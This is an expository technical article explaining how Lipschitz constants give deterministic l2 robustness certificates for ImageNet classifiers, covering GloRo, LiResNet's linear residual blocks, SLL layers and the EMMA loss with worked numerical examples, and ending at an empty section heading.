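# Lipschitz residual networks for deterministic ℓ2 certification on ImageNet

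## How a Lipschitz constant certifies an image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Deep neural networks classify ordinary photographs well, but someone who tries to fool them usually can. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every network and image they tried, they found a hardly visible change that led to a wrong prediction. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. On AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

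Many defences followed, but most held up only until somebody built or tuned a better attack, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Certified robustness replaces testing against attacks with a proof. One family of proofs uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that factor is small and known, one pass of an image through the network is enough to prove that no small perturbation changes the predicted class. The proof is deterministic, whereas randomized smoothing, the main alternative, leaves a small probability of a false certificate. For years the Lipschitz approach gave useful results only on small images. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) extended it to ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on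 ImageNet*.

### Radii, certificates and accuracy

A perturbation is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and its ℓ2 length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The inputs within ℓ2 distance ε of an image form the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around it. With pixel values scaled to the range 0 to 1, papers usually report results at ε = 36/255 (about 0.14) or ε = 1.

Both radii are small for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, the usual input for ImageNet. The image has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of length 36/255, or 36 grey levels, changes each value by only 36/√150,528, or about 0.09 of a grey level, if it is spread evenly. At ε = 1 the change is about 0.66 of a grey level. An attacker could also concentrate a perturbation of length 36/255, shifting 1,296 values by one grey level each or a single value by 36 levels.

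Perturbations within these budgets can still make an ordinary network misclassify images. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes an attack on a normally trained ResNet-50, a common ImageNet model. Its success rate was 40.4% at a perturbation length of 10 grey levels, 60.6% at 32 (just short of the 36/255 radius) and 89.4% at 80.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a different search might find a shorter perturbation, so a failed attack may reflect a strong model or a weak attack. A certificate gives a lower bound on that length by proving that the predicted class is the same everywhere within a given radius of an input.

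A certificate does not prove that the predicted class is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at radius ε. Papers also call this VRA (verified-robust accuracy) or CRA (certified robust accuracy). Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, certified or not.

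Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, report all of these for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. Their network had a clean accuracy of 77.0%. At ε = 36/255, it classified 69.2% of the images correctly under attack and certified 58.4%. The true share of images on which it is both correct and robust lies somewhere between those two figures. Such bounds hold for only one radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε from its usual value in attack-based ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

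### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the network predicts class j for an image x, and take any rival class i. The margin between them is f_j(x) − f_i(x), the score of j minus the score of i, and the rival can win only if some perturbation brings the margin down to zero. Let K_ji be the Lipschitz constant of this difference, or any number at least as large. By the definition of a Lipschitz constant, a perturbation δ changes the margin by at most K_ji‖δ‖, so

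f_j(x + δ) − f_i(x + δ) ≥ f_j(x) − f_i(x) − K_ji‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

(f_j(x) − f_i(x)) / K_ji.

Within that radius class i cannot overtake class j. The certified radius of the image is the smallest such value over all rivals.

What remains is to find K_ji. The last layer of a classifier is normally linear, so the score of class i is w_i · h(x) plus a constant, where h(x) is the output of the penultimate layer and w_i is the weight vector of the class. The margin then depends on h(x) only through (w_j − w_i) · h(x). If K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network up to the penultimate layer, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

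K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) stated this certificate together with a cruder one that needs only the Lipschitz constant L of the whole score vector. The difference between two scores is the dot product of the score vector with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. Every margin therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L, and the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. The two versions agree when the classes' weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. When two classes have similar weight vectors, ‖w_j − w_i‖ is small and the pairwise version certifies more.

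Suppose an image has class scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4, and the pair constants between the top class and the other two are 0.5 and 1.4. The second class trails by 0.4, so it cannot overtake the top class within a radius of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The third class trails by 0.6, but that margin can shrink much faster, so its radius is only 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.43, and is set by the third class rather than the runner-up. With L = 1, the cruder formula gives 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28, about a third less. Both formulas certify the image at ε = 36/255, and neither certifies it at ε = 1.

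### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can't be read directly from its weights, but it is at most the product of the factors by which each layer can stretch distances. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. For a linear layer, including a convolution, the factor is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the layer's matrix. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a factor of 1, so the product of the linear layers' spectral norms bounds the whole network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks in practice, but warns that it can be far too conservative.

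Power iteration estimates the spectral norm. It starts from a random vector, applies the matrix and then its transpose, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round amplifies the directions that the matrix stretches most, until the vector points along the direction of greatest stretch. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, a start halfway between the axes gives estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00 in successive rounds. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that automatic differentiation can supply the transpose step, so the algorithm works for any linear layer without special code. During training, one round per step is enough if the program reuses the vector from the previous step.

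The product is usually useless for a network trained in the normal way. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but their product is about 790,000. With that value for L, a lead of 10 points over the runner-up would certify a radius of about 0.000009.

Most of this is slack in the bound. Multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Consider a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) identifies this misalignment as one of two causes of the gap between computed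 and observed constants. The other is that ReLU and max pooling tend to shrink distances, but the product counts each as a factor of 1.

Leino and colleagues measured the gap on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They compared a normally trained network with one trained for certification with their own method, GloRo. They computed the upper bound and also used optimization to search for pairs of inputs between which a margin changes as steeply as possible.

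| Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 36/255 | Normal training | GloRo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 35.9% | 35.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Certified accuracy | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | 22,000,000 | 12.5 |
| Steepest slope found anywhere | 360 | 5.9 |
| Steepest slope found near a test image, on average | 40.7 | 0.8 |

The search can miss steeper pairs, so the true constants may be somewhat higher than those in the last two rows. Even so, the bound for the normally trained network is about 60,000 times the steepest slope the search found. About a fifth of the test images survived the attack on this network, but the bound could certify none of them. A tighter bound would not have helped either, because a slope of 360 is already too steep for most margins. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10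 image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network, whose margin declined more slowly, certified the same image to about 0.24. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested in 2013 that training should penalize the bound of each layer.

### Global and local constants

Certifying an image requires knowing only how steep the network is inside the ball around that image. This local Lipschitz constant is never larger than the global one, and on the normally trained Tiny-ImageNet network, the slopes near test images were about a ninth of the steepest slope anywhere. But local constants take a lot of computation, since each new image needs its own. Developers compute the global constant once, after training, and each certificate then requires one subtraction and one division per rival class.

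Leino and colleagues proved that a global constant can, in principle, certify every image that a local constant can, which had been an open question. If two images of different classes both have a certified radius of ε, they must lie more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would have two labels. One can therefore draw a boundary midway between the classes and define a new score as the distance to that boundary divided by ε. This score has the same slope, 1/ε, everywhere, so its global constant is enough to certify those images. The theorem establishes only that such a function exists. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it and that the product bound may not bound its Lipschitz constant tightly.

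### Layers that preserve length

One way to control the bound is to build every layer with a constant of 1. An orthogonal layer, for which WᵀW is the identity, preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². All its singular values equal 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1 for any number of such layers. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions must discard some directions, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its constant is still 1.

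Ordinary gradient steps would destroy orthogonality, so these methods usually train a free matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one on each forward pass. The Björck method, for instance, repeatedly replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Over four rounds, this moves a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. The Cayley transform produces an orthogonal matrix in one step but requires computing a matrix inverse.

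A layer could also satisfy the bound with less computation by dividing its matrix by its spectral norm. That fixes the largest singular value at 1 but lets the others be smaller, which reduces the margin. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, argued that a network can reach the maximum slope the bound allows only if every layer, including the activations, preserves the length of the gradient. They proved that if a network has spectral norms of at most 1 and activations like ReLU, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere, then it is linear.

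The absolute value |x| is a simple example of this problem. Under the norm constraint, a network can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), apply ReLU and add the results with weights 1/√2. The output is |x|/2, which has half the slope of |x| and therefore half the margin. Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with sorting. The simplest version, which later papers call MinMax, takes units in pairs and outputs the smaller value and then the larger. It only reorders numbers, so it preserves length. MinMax turns the same pair into −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2, and a final layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 recovers |x| exactly.

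MinMax also outperformed ReLU on real images. In Leino and colleagues' networks, it raised certified accuracy from 51.0% to 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.6% to 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The ReLU network certified fewer Tiny-ImageNet images even though its Lipschitz bound was smaller, 7.7 against 12.5. A smaller constant does not by itself improve certification, because the certificate depends on the ratio of the margins to the constant, and scaling down all the scores shrinks both together.

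### GloRo and the class for "not certified"

GloRo, short for "globally robust", leaves the layers free and makes the bound part of what the network learns. It adds one output to the scores, for an artificial class ⊥ that means "not certified". If the ordinary prediction is j, the score of the new class is

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε·K_ji).

This is the highest value that any other class could reach, relative to j, under a perturbation of length ε. If f_j(x) is larger, the network outputs j, and the prediction is certified at radius ε. Otherwise, the network outputs ⊥. This rule is equivalent to the margin certificate above, because f_j > f_i + ε·K_ji holds exactly when (f_j − f_i)/K_ji exceeds ε.

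In the earlier example, with ε = 0.4, the raised scores of the rival classes are 1.8 and 1.96. Both are below 2.0, so the prediction stands. With ε = 0.5, they are 1.85 and 2.1, and the network abstains because the class that was in last place now scores above 2.0.

Because ⊥ is an ordinary output, standard training methods apply. The correct label is never ⊥, so the loss penalizes the network whenever ⊥ comes too close to having the highest score. The constants K_ji depend on the weights, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by widening the margins or by lowering the constants. The upper bounds in the table, 22 million after normal training and 12.5 with GloRo, show how strong the second effect is. Leino and colleagues ran power iteration to convergence for the final certificates, and their CIFAR-10 network then needed 0.4 seconds to certify the entire test set.

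Orthogonal layers guarantee a constant of 1, but each layer includes a conversion to an orthogonal matrix, which adds time to every forward and backward pass of training. GloRo adds only the power iteration, and it lets some layers stretch while others shrink, so long as the product of their Lipschitz constants stays low. The two approaches had similar certified accuracy in 2021. At ε = 36/255 on CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues listed 59.1% for Cayley layers, 58.7% for BCOP, another orthogonal design, and 58.4% for GloRo, and cautioned that the architectures and training set-ups differed. The methods' computing requirements differed more clearly, and Hu and colleagues chose GloRo as the starting point for ImageNet because it needed the least time and memory of the leading methods.

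## The linear residual block

GloRo can certify any network whose layers have computable Lipschitz bounds, but the network must also be trainable. Hu and colleagues wanted larger and deeper models than earlier certified training had used, and plain stacks of convolutions become harder to train as they grow, because the gradient can shrink almost to nothing before it reaches the first layers. Ordinary image classifiers avoid this with residual blocks, which output x + g(x). The branch g typically consists of two or three convolutions with activations between them, and a skip connection carries the input x past the branch unchanged. The block therefore passes on both its input and the gradient even if the branch does nothing useful. For certification, the difficulty is bounding the Lipschitz constant of the sum.

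### Why x + g(x) is hard to bound

Suppose the branch has Lipschitz constant K_g and two inputs differ by a vector d. The skip connection passes on d unchanged, and the branch adds a difference of length at most K_g‖d‖. By the triangle inequality, the two outputs of the block differ by at most (1 + K_g)‖d‖. So 1 + K_g is a valid Lipschitz bound for the block, and it takes almost no computation once K_g is known.

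The bound is exact only if the branch stretches some difference d by the full factor K_g without turning it. If the branch also turns d through an angle θ, the length of the sum is √(1 + K_g² + 2K_g cos θ) times ‖d‖. With K_g = 1, the bound is 2 at every angle, while the actual factor falls from 2 at 0° to about 1.41 at 90°, 1 at 120° and 0 at 180°.

A skew-symmetric matrix, for which Aᵀ = −A, turns every vector through 90°, because x · Ax is always zero. The simplest example maps (a, b) to (−b, a), a quarter turn of the plane, and has norm 1. If the branch is this matrix, then

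‖x + Ax‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x · Ax + ‖Ax‖² = 2‖x‖²,

so the block's true constant is √2, while the bound is 2. Twelve such blocks in a row stretch every vector by exactly (√2)¹² = 64, but the product of their bounds is 2¹² = 4,096. An image whose margin deserves a certified radius of 0.64 would get 0.01.

Convolutions can behave this way too. A filter with weights ½, 0 and −½, a simple edge detector, computes half the difference between a pixel's two neighbours. It is skew-symmetric, and its norm is almost 1 on a long row of pixels. Shrinking the branch reduces the slack but does not remove it. With a skew-symmetric branch of norm 0.1, twelve blocks have a true Lipschitz constant of about 1.06, but the bound is about 3.1.

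Computing the exact constant of the whole block instead is impractical during training. If the branch is W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is ReLU, the slope of the block at x is the matrix I + W₂D(x)W₁, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with ones for active units and zeros for inactive ones. The exact constant is the largest norm among all the slopes that occur across inputs, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. Hu and colleagues concluded that the fast bounds for conventional residual networks are loose, and changed the block.

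A loose bound also distorts training. GloRo's loss penalizes the computed bound, and 1 + K_g can only be lowered by weakening the branch, even when the branch doesn't raise the block's true Lipschitz constant above 1. For example, the branch g(x) = −x/2 makes the block halve all distances, but the block's computed bound is 1.5. No branch can bring the bound below 1, and it reaches 1 only when the branch is constant.

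### Taking the activation out of the branch

LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet, uses a branch that is a single convolution with no activation. Write W for its kernel, the array of weights that the convolution slides across the image. The skip connection is a convolution too. Its kernel, Δ, has a 1 at the centre for each channel's connection to itself and zeros everywhere else, so convolving any input with Δ returns that input. Convolution is linear in the kernel, and the two parts therefore merge:

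x + W ∗ x = (Δ + W) ∗ x.

The block is now one convolution, with kernel Δ + W, and its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of that convolution. In the edge-detector example, the merged kernel has weights ½, 1 and −½. Power iteration on this kernel converges to √2 on a long row of pixels, whereas the separate norms of the skip and the branch add up to 2. The merged kernel already accounts for how the branch's output aligns with its input, so the program doesn't have to calculate that alignment separately.

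A stack of such blocks with no activations between them would collapse into one linear map. LiResNet therefore applies MinMax after the addition, which leaves the block's bound at the spectral norm of Δ + W. The design removes the slack inside each block, but not the slack from multiplying the norms of successive blocks, because the network as a whole still relies on the product bound.

In practice the block has two further factors:

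y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x),

where L is the number of blocks and β is a trainable scale. The factor 1/√L keeps the total effect of the branches from growing with depth. If every branch were the skew-symmetric matrix of norm 1 and β were 1, each of 12 blocks would have the constant √(1 + 1/12), and together they would stretch distances by about 1.6 instead of 64. Even if every branch pointed exactly the same way as its input, the product would be about 21 instead of 4,096. The scale β lets training strengthen or weaken the branch without changing every weight of the convolution. Both factors become part of the merged kernel, Δ + (β/√L)W, so the computed norm accounts for them.

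Self-attention, which vision transformers use to combine information across an image, is unsuitable for this scheme because its standard dot-product form has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

### The same functions as a plain network

A LiResNet computes nothing that a plain convolutional network could not, because its linear residual block is just a convolution followed by MinMax. Conversely, for any kernel V in a plain layer with equal numbers of input and output channels, and any nonzero β, the branch weights W = √L(V − Δ)/β give a linear residual block with exactly the same output. The Lipschitz bound is also the same, since it comes from power iteration on the same kernel in both cases.

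So the advantage over a plain network has to come from training, which differs in two ways. The first is the starting point. A plain layer usually starts from random weights, and a large random square matrix has a greatest stretch about twice its typical stretch. When scaled to norm 1, such a layer therefore shrinks a typical difference by about half. The difference shrinks by a factor of 64 over 6 layers, about 4,000 over 12, and about 260,000 over 18. This rough calculation applies only at the start of training, but it indicates how little margin a deep plain network has when its loss penalizes the product of the norms. A linear residual block starts closer to the identity, whose singular values all equal 1, so its typical and greatest stretch are much closer together. In that respect, it initially resembles an orthogonal layer.

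The second difference is the size of the steps. Let c = β/√L and hold β fixed for the moment. The gradient with respect to W is c times the gradient with respect to the merged kernel, and a change in W changes the merged kernel by c times as much. Gradient descent therefore moves the merged kernel c² times as far as it would move a plain kernel with the same learning rate. With 12 blocks and β = 1, c² is 1/12.

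This is a special case of a result by Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*. They considered a sum of two convolutions with fixed scales α_A and α_B. They proved that a single convolution produces the same outputs after any number of training steps if it starts from the weighted sum of the two kernels and its gradients are multiplied by α_A² + α_B². The proof covers gradient descent with or without momentum. *Reparameterization through Spatial Gradient Scaling* (2023) extends the idea to branches whose kernels cover different areas, where the multiplier varies with position in the kernel.

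If β is trainable, this strict equivalence no longer holds for the linear residual block, because a training step changes the product of β and W differently from a single kernel. Weight decay also acts differently on the two forms. It pulls weights towards zero, so it moves a plain layer's kernel towards the zero map, but if it acts on the branch weights of a linear residual block, it moves the merged kernel towards the identity.

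### Evidence from ordinary image classifiers

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2017) had already tried the same rewriting in *DiracNets*, on networks with no certificates. They wrote each kernel as a scaled identity plus a scaled, normalized set of weights, with the scales starting at 1 and 0.1. They put the activation after the sum, as LiResNet does, and merged the parts into one kernel after training. On CIFAR-10, the rewriting made no difference at 10 or 16 layers. At 34 layers, DiracNet reached 92.8% accuracy and the plain network 91.2%. The plain network fell to 88% at 52 layers. At 100 layers, DiracNet still had 92.4% accuracy, while the plain network failed to converge and reached only 40% on both training and validation images.

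The plain network did as badly on the images it was trained on, so overfitting does not explain the 40%. The 100-layer plain network could represent every function the DiracNet could, but gradient descent did not find one that performed as well.

On ImageNet, the 34-layer DiracNet reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for an ordinary residual network of the same size. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried the rewriting inside ordinary residual networks. It did not raise accuracy on CIFAR, but it made a 28-layer network insensitive to its starting weights, even when these were as small as 10⁻⁸.

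In *RepVGG*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a more controlled comparison on ImageNet by training a network with 28 convolutional layers for 120 epochs in several forms. All but the last form in this table can be merged into the same plain network after training.

| Form of each 3 × 3 layer during training | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Plain convolution | 72.39% |
| Fixed identity added to the kernel | 73.51% |
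| DiracNet form | 73.97% |
| Convolution plus identity branch, each with batch normalization | 74.79% |
| The same, plus a 1 × 1 convolution branch | 75.14% |
| The same three branches, with a ReLU in each | 75.69% |

The second row is the closest to LiResNet's block, and it gains only 1.1 points over the plain network. Much of the further gain depends on batch normalization, which rescales each branch by the statistics of the current batch of images. This makes a branch nonlinear during training, which Ding and colleagues gave as the reason their branches did better than a rewritten kernel. When they removed normalization from the identity branch alone, accuracy fell from 75.14% to 74.18%. A linear residual block has no batch normalization inside it, so RepVGG's full gain is a poor guide to the gain from LiResNet's block.

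In the last row, adding a ReLU to each branch raised accuracy by half a point. A network that must keep its branches linear forgoes whatever gain such activations would bring. Speed is almost the only reason to accept that loss in an ordinary classifier, but in a certified classifier, linear branches make the bound much tighter.

Both sets of experiments measured clean accuracy, and neither constrained the network's Lipschitz bound. They show that rewriting a kernel around the identity can keep very deep networks from failing and slightly improves the accuracy of moderately deep ones. Testing whether it also helps certification would require training with a Lipschitz penalty.

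### Depth with a Lipschitz penalty

Hu and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. They compared plain networks, ordinary residual networks and linear residual networks, each with 6, 12 and 18 blocks. All had the same width and were trained with the same loss, EMMA, which lowers the scores of all rival classes at once.

The comparison separates the two problems that the linear block is meant to solve. Plain and linear residual networks have equally tight bounds for each layer, so a difference between them reflects how well they train. Ordinary and linear residual networks both have skip connections, so they differ mainly in the looseness of the 1 + K_g bound and the activation inside the branch. The activation should favour the ordinary block.

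The plain networks lost certified accuracy as they became deeper, and the ordinary residual networks gained little from extra depth. The linear residual networks had the highest certified accuracy and continued to improve as blocks were added. Therefore, neither skip connections alone nor a tight bound for each layer alone was enough for a network to benefit much from depth.

The gains flattened in runs with up to 36 blocks. Zagoruyko and Komodakis saw something similar in both DiracNets and ordinary residual networks, without any Lipschitz penalty, and suspected that the deeper layers make little use of their parameters. Depth has a further drawback in a certified network, because each additional block adds a factor to the product bound. If each factor exceeds its block's real contribution by only 2%, 36 blocks roughly double the bound.

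### Residual blocks with a guaranteed constant of 1

A linear branch is not the only way to escape 1 + K_g. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, kept an activation in the branch and chose the weights so that the whole block provably has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL, computes

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b),

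where W is now a matrix and T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. The same W appears on both sides of the activation, so the branch can only push back against the directions it responds to.

In one dimension, with W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The residual branch has a constant of 2, so the triangle inequality gives only the looser bound of 3.

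The general proof is short. Let d be the difference between two inputs and s the resulting difference in the outputs of the activation. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so each s_i lies between 0 and (Wᵀd)_i, and s_i² ≤ s_i(Wᵀd)_i. Expanding the square gives

‖d − 2WT⁻¹s‖² = ‖d‖² − 4 Σ s_i(Wᵀd)_i/T_i + 4‖WT⁻¹s‖².

The condition on T keeps the last term at or below 4 Σ s_i²/T_i. The middle term subtracts at least this much, so the total is at most ‖d‖².

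It remains to choose T cheaply. An earlier layer, CPL, sets every entry to the squared spectral norm of W. SLL uses weighted row sums of the absolute values in WᵀW, with trainable positive weights q:

T_i = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij · q_j/q_i.

This needs neither power iteration nor a matrix inverse. Despite having 41 million parameters, the smallest SLL network took 20 seconds per training epoch on CIFAR-10, while a 21-million-parameter network of Cayley layers took 30 seconds.

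Araujo and colleagues point out that their proof of the SLL guarantee needs an activation like ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid and does not cover sorting activations such as MinMax. With MinMax, the guarantee can fail. Suppose W and T are both the 2 × 2 identity and the bias b is zero. When u > v, the layer with MinMax maps (u, v) to (u − 2v, v − 2u), so it sends (1, −1) to (3, −3) and triples differences in that direction. SLL also cannot change the resolution or the number of channels by itself. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library of such layers, merges extra convolutions into the block to get around this. The linear residual block has the same limitation because x and Conv(x) must have the same shape to be added, so LiResNet uses other layers to change the shape.

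Published scores are a poor basis for choosing between the two blocks. The original SLL code added 10⁻⁶ to the denominator of q_j/q_i to avoid division by zero. This made T slightly too small, so the layers were no longer guaranteed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Kai Hu, the LiResNet paper's lead author, reported the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results in October 2023. One of their two corrections replaced the weights with exponentials, which cannot reach zero. With this correction, the certified accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at ε = 36/255 and from 27.3% to 20.6% at ε = 1. At the smaller radius, the corrected network is only 0.4 points ahead of a CPL network with the same 236 million parameters.

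Those networks also differ from LiResNet in size, loss and overall layout. To compare the blocks alone, Hu and colleagues replaced the linear residual blocks in their own network with SLL layers, and they decided to keep the linear block.

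## Losses that enlarge the margin over every rival class

The linear residual block tightens the Lipschitz bound, but a certified radius is a margin divided by that bound, so the margins matter just as much. Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not by itself produce large certificates, because training must also push the decision boundary away from the images. The loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, influences how strongly and in which directions the boundary is pushed. Certificates are valid whatever loss was used in training, but a network trained with a poor loss certifies few images.

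### GloRo's losses and the nearest rival

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum, and the loss is −log of the probability of the correct class. Leino and colleagues applied this to the scores with the extra class ⊥ included. For an image with label y, the loss is

−log [ exp f_y / (Σ_i exp f_i + exp f_⊥) ].

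Leino and colleagues obtained higher certified accuracy with a second loss, modelled on TRADES, a 2019 method that trains on attacked images and balances accuracy against robustness. GloRo's version is the cross-entropy without the extra class ⊥, plus λ times a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when ⊥ is added. A larger λ favours robustness, and for Tiny-ImageNet they raised it from 1.2 to 10 during training. The original TRADES underestimates the worst case because it uses an attack to find harmful perturbations, whereas GloRo's version overestimates it because f_⊥ assumes the largest change that the Lipschitz bound allows.

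Both losses account for robustness only through f_⊥, the raised score of a single rival class. Reducing the Lipschitz bound increases the radius against all rivals, because nearly all of the bound is common to every pair of classes, but the robust part of the loss widens only one margin at a time.

An image may have only one or two plausible rival classes in a ten-class dataset, but when there are hundreds of classes, several rivals can be almost equally close. Once training has widened the margin over one of them, another becomes the closest. Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a LiResNet trained with GloRo's TRADES loss by checking, after each epoch (one pass through the training data), whether the class with the second-highest score for an image had changed. During the first 100 epochs, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images, compared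 with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

Hu and colleagues argue that this makes training inefficient at best, and that at worst one epoch undoes the progress of the previous one. The counts alone don't show which of these is happening, or whether two rivals with nearly equal scores are swapping places because of small fluctuations, which would do no harm.

### How EMMA raises every rival

EMMA, the replacement that Hu and colleagues proposed, leaves out ⊥ during training and raises the scores of all the rivals. It also measures margins from the correct class y, whereas GloRo measures them from the class that the network predicts. For each rival i, EMMA first computes the certified radius of that pair:

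κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi.

This is negative if the rival is already ahead. EMMA then limits the value to the range from 0 to the target radius ε:

ε̃_i = min(max(κ_i, 0), ε).

The loss is a cross-entropy in which every rival's score is higher by ε̃_i·K_yi:

ℓ = −log [ exp f_y / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε̃_i·K_yi) ],

where the sum includes the correct class, with ε̃_y = 0.

If a rival class scores higher than the correct class, the loss leaves the rival's score unchanged, so for that pair it is ordinary cross-entropy. If the rival scores lower by more than ε·K_yi, the most it could gain on the correct class within radius ε, the loss adds that full amount to the rival's score. If the rival scores lower by less than ε·K_yi, the loss adds κ_i·K_yi = f_y − f_i, which makes the two scores equal.

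In the in-between case, the raised score is always f_y, so the rival's own score f_i cancels out of the formula. If the program differentiated through ε̃_i, f_i would drop out of the gradient, and training would not widen the margin for the pairs that most need it. Hu and colleagues therefore treat ε̃_i as a constant during each gradient step and recompute it at the next. Because f_i cancels, the value of the loss stays the same while such a margin grows from zero to the target, so the loss curve may not show this progress.

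The gradients show what the loss rewards. Let p_i be the softmax probability of class i computed from the raised scores. Then, for each rival,

∂ℓ/∂f_i = p_i and ∂ℓ/∂K_yi = p_i·ε̃_i.

Training pushes every rival's score down in proportion to p_i, so close rivals are pushed down most. The penalty on the Lipschitz constant has the extra factor ε̃_i, which is zero whenever the rival scores higher than the true class. Training therefore works to put the two classes in the right order first, and penalizes the Lipschitz constant only once the true class is ahead.

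EMMA's balance resembles the one in TRADES, but EMMA adjusts it separately for each image and rival class, without a weight λ. The target radius ε is still a hyperparameter, which Hu and colleagues raised gradually during training. To certify images after training, they returned to GloRo's original rule with ⊥.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 and three rivals score 1.9, 1.0 and 2.5. All pair constants are 1 and ε is 0.2. The network misclassifies the image because the third rival leads by 0.5. The last column of the table is for a simpler loss that raises every rival's score by the full ε·K_yi.

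| Rival's score | κ_i | ε̃_i | Raised score in EMMA | p_i in EMMA | Lipschitz penalty in EMMA | Lipschitz penalty with a fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.088 |

Plain cross-entropy gives a loss of about 1.37, EMMA 1.41 and the fixed margin 1.52. Although these losses are close, the total Lipschitz penalty is more than three times as large with the fixed margin (0.156) as in EMMA (0.046). More than half of the fixed margin's penalty comes from the rival that is ahead.

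If training lowers the first rival's score from 1.9 to 1.85, its κ_i rises to 0.15 and its raised score is still 2.0. EMMA's loss stays at 1.41 even though the margin has grown by half. The loss starts to fall only when the rival's score drops below 1.8.

For this image, the predicted class is the rival at 2.5 and the correct class comes second, so GloRo sets f_⊥ to the correct class's score plus 0.2. Lowering f_⊥, as GloRo's cross-entropy does, therefore also lowers the score that training should raise. The net effect is still to raise the correct score, but with a strength of 0.57, compared with 0.75 for plain cross-entropy. EMMA avoids this conflict by measuring every margin from the label.

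### Problems with a fixed margin

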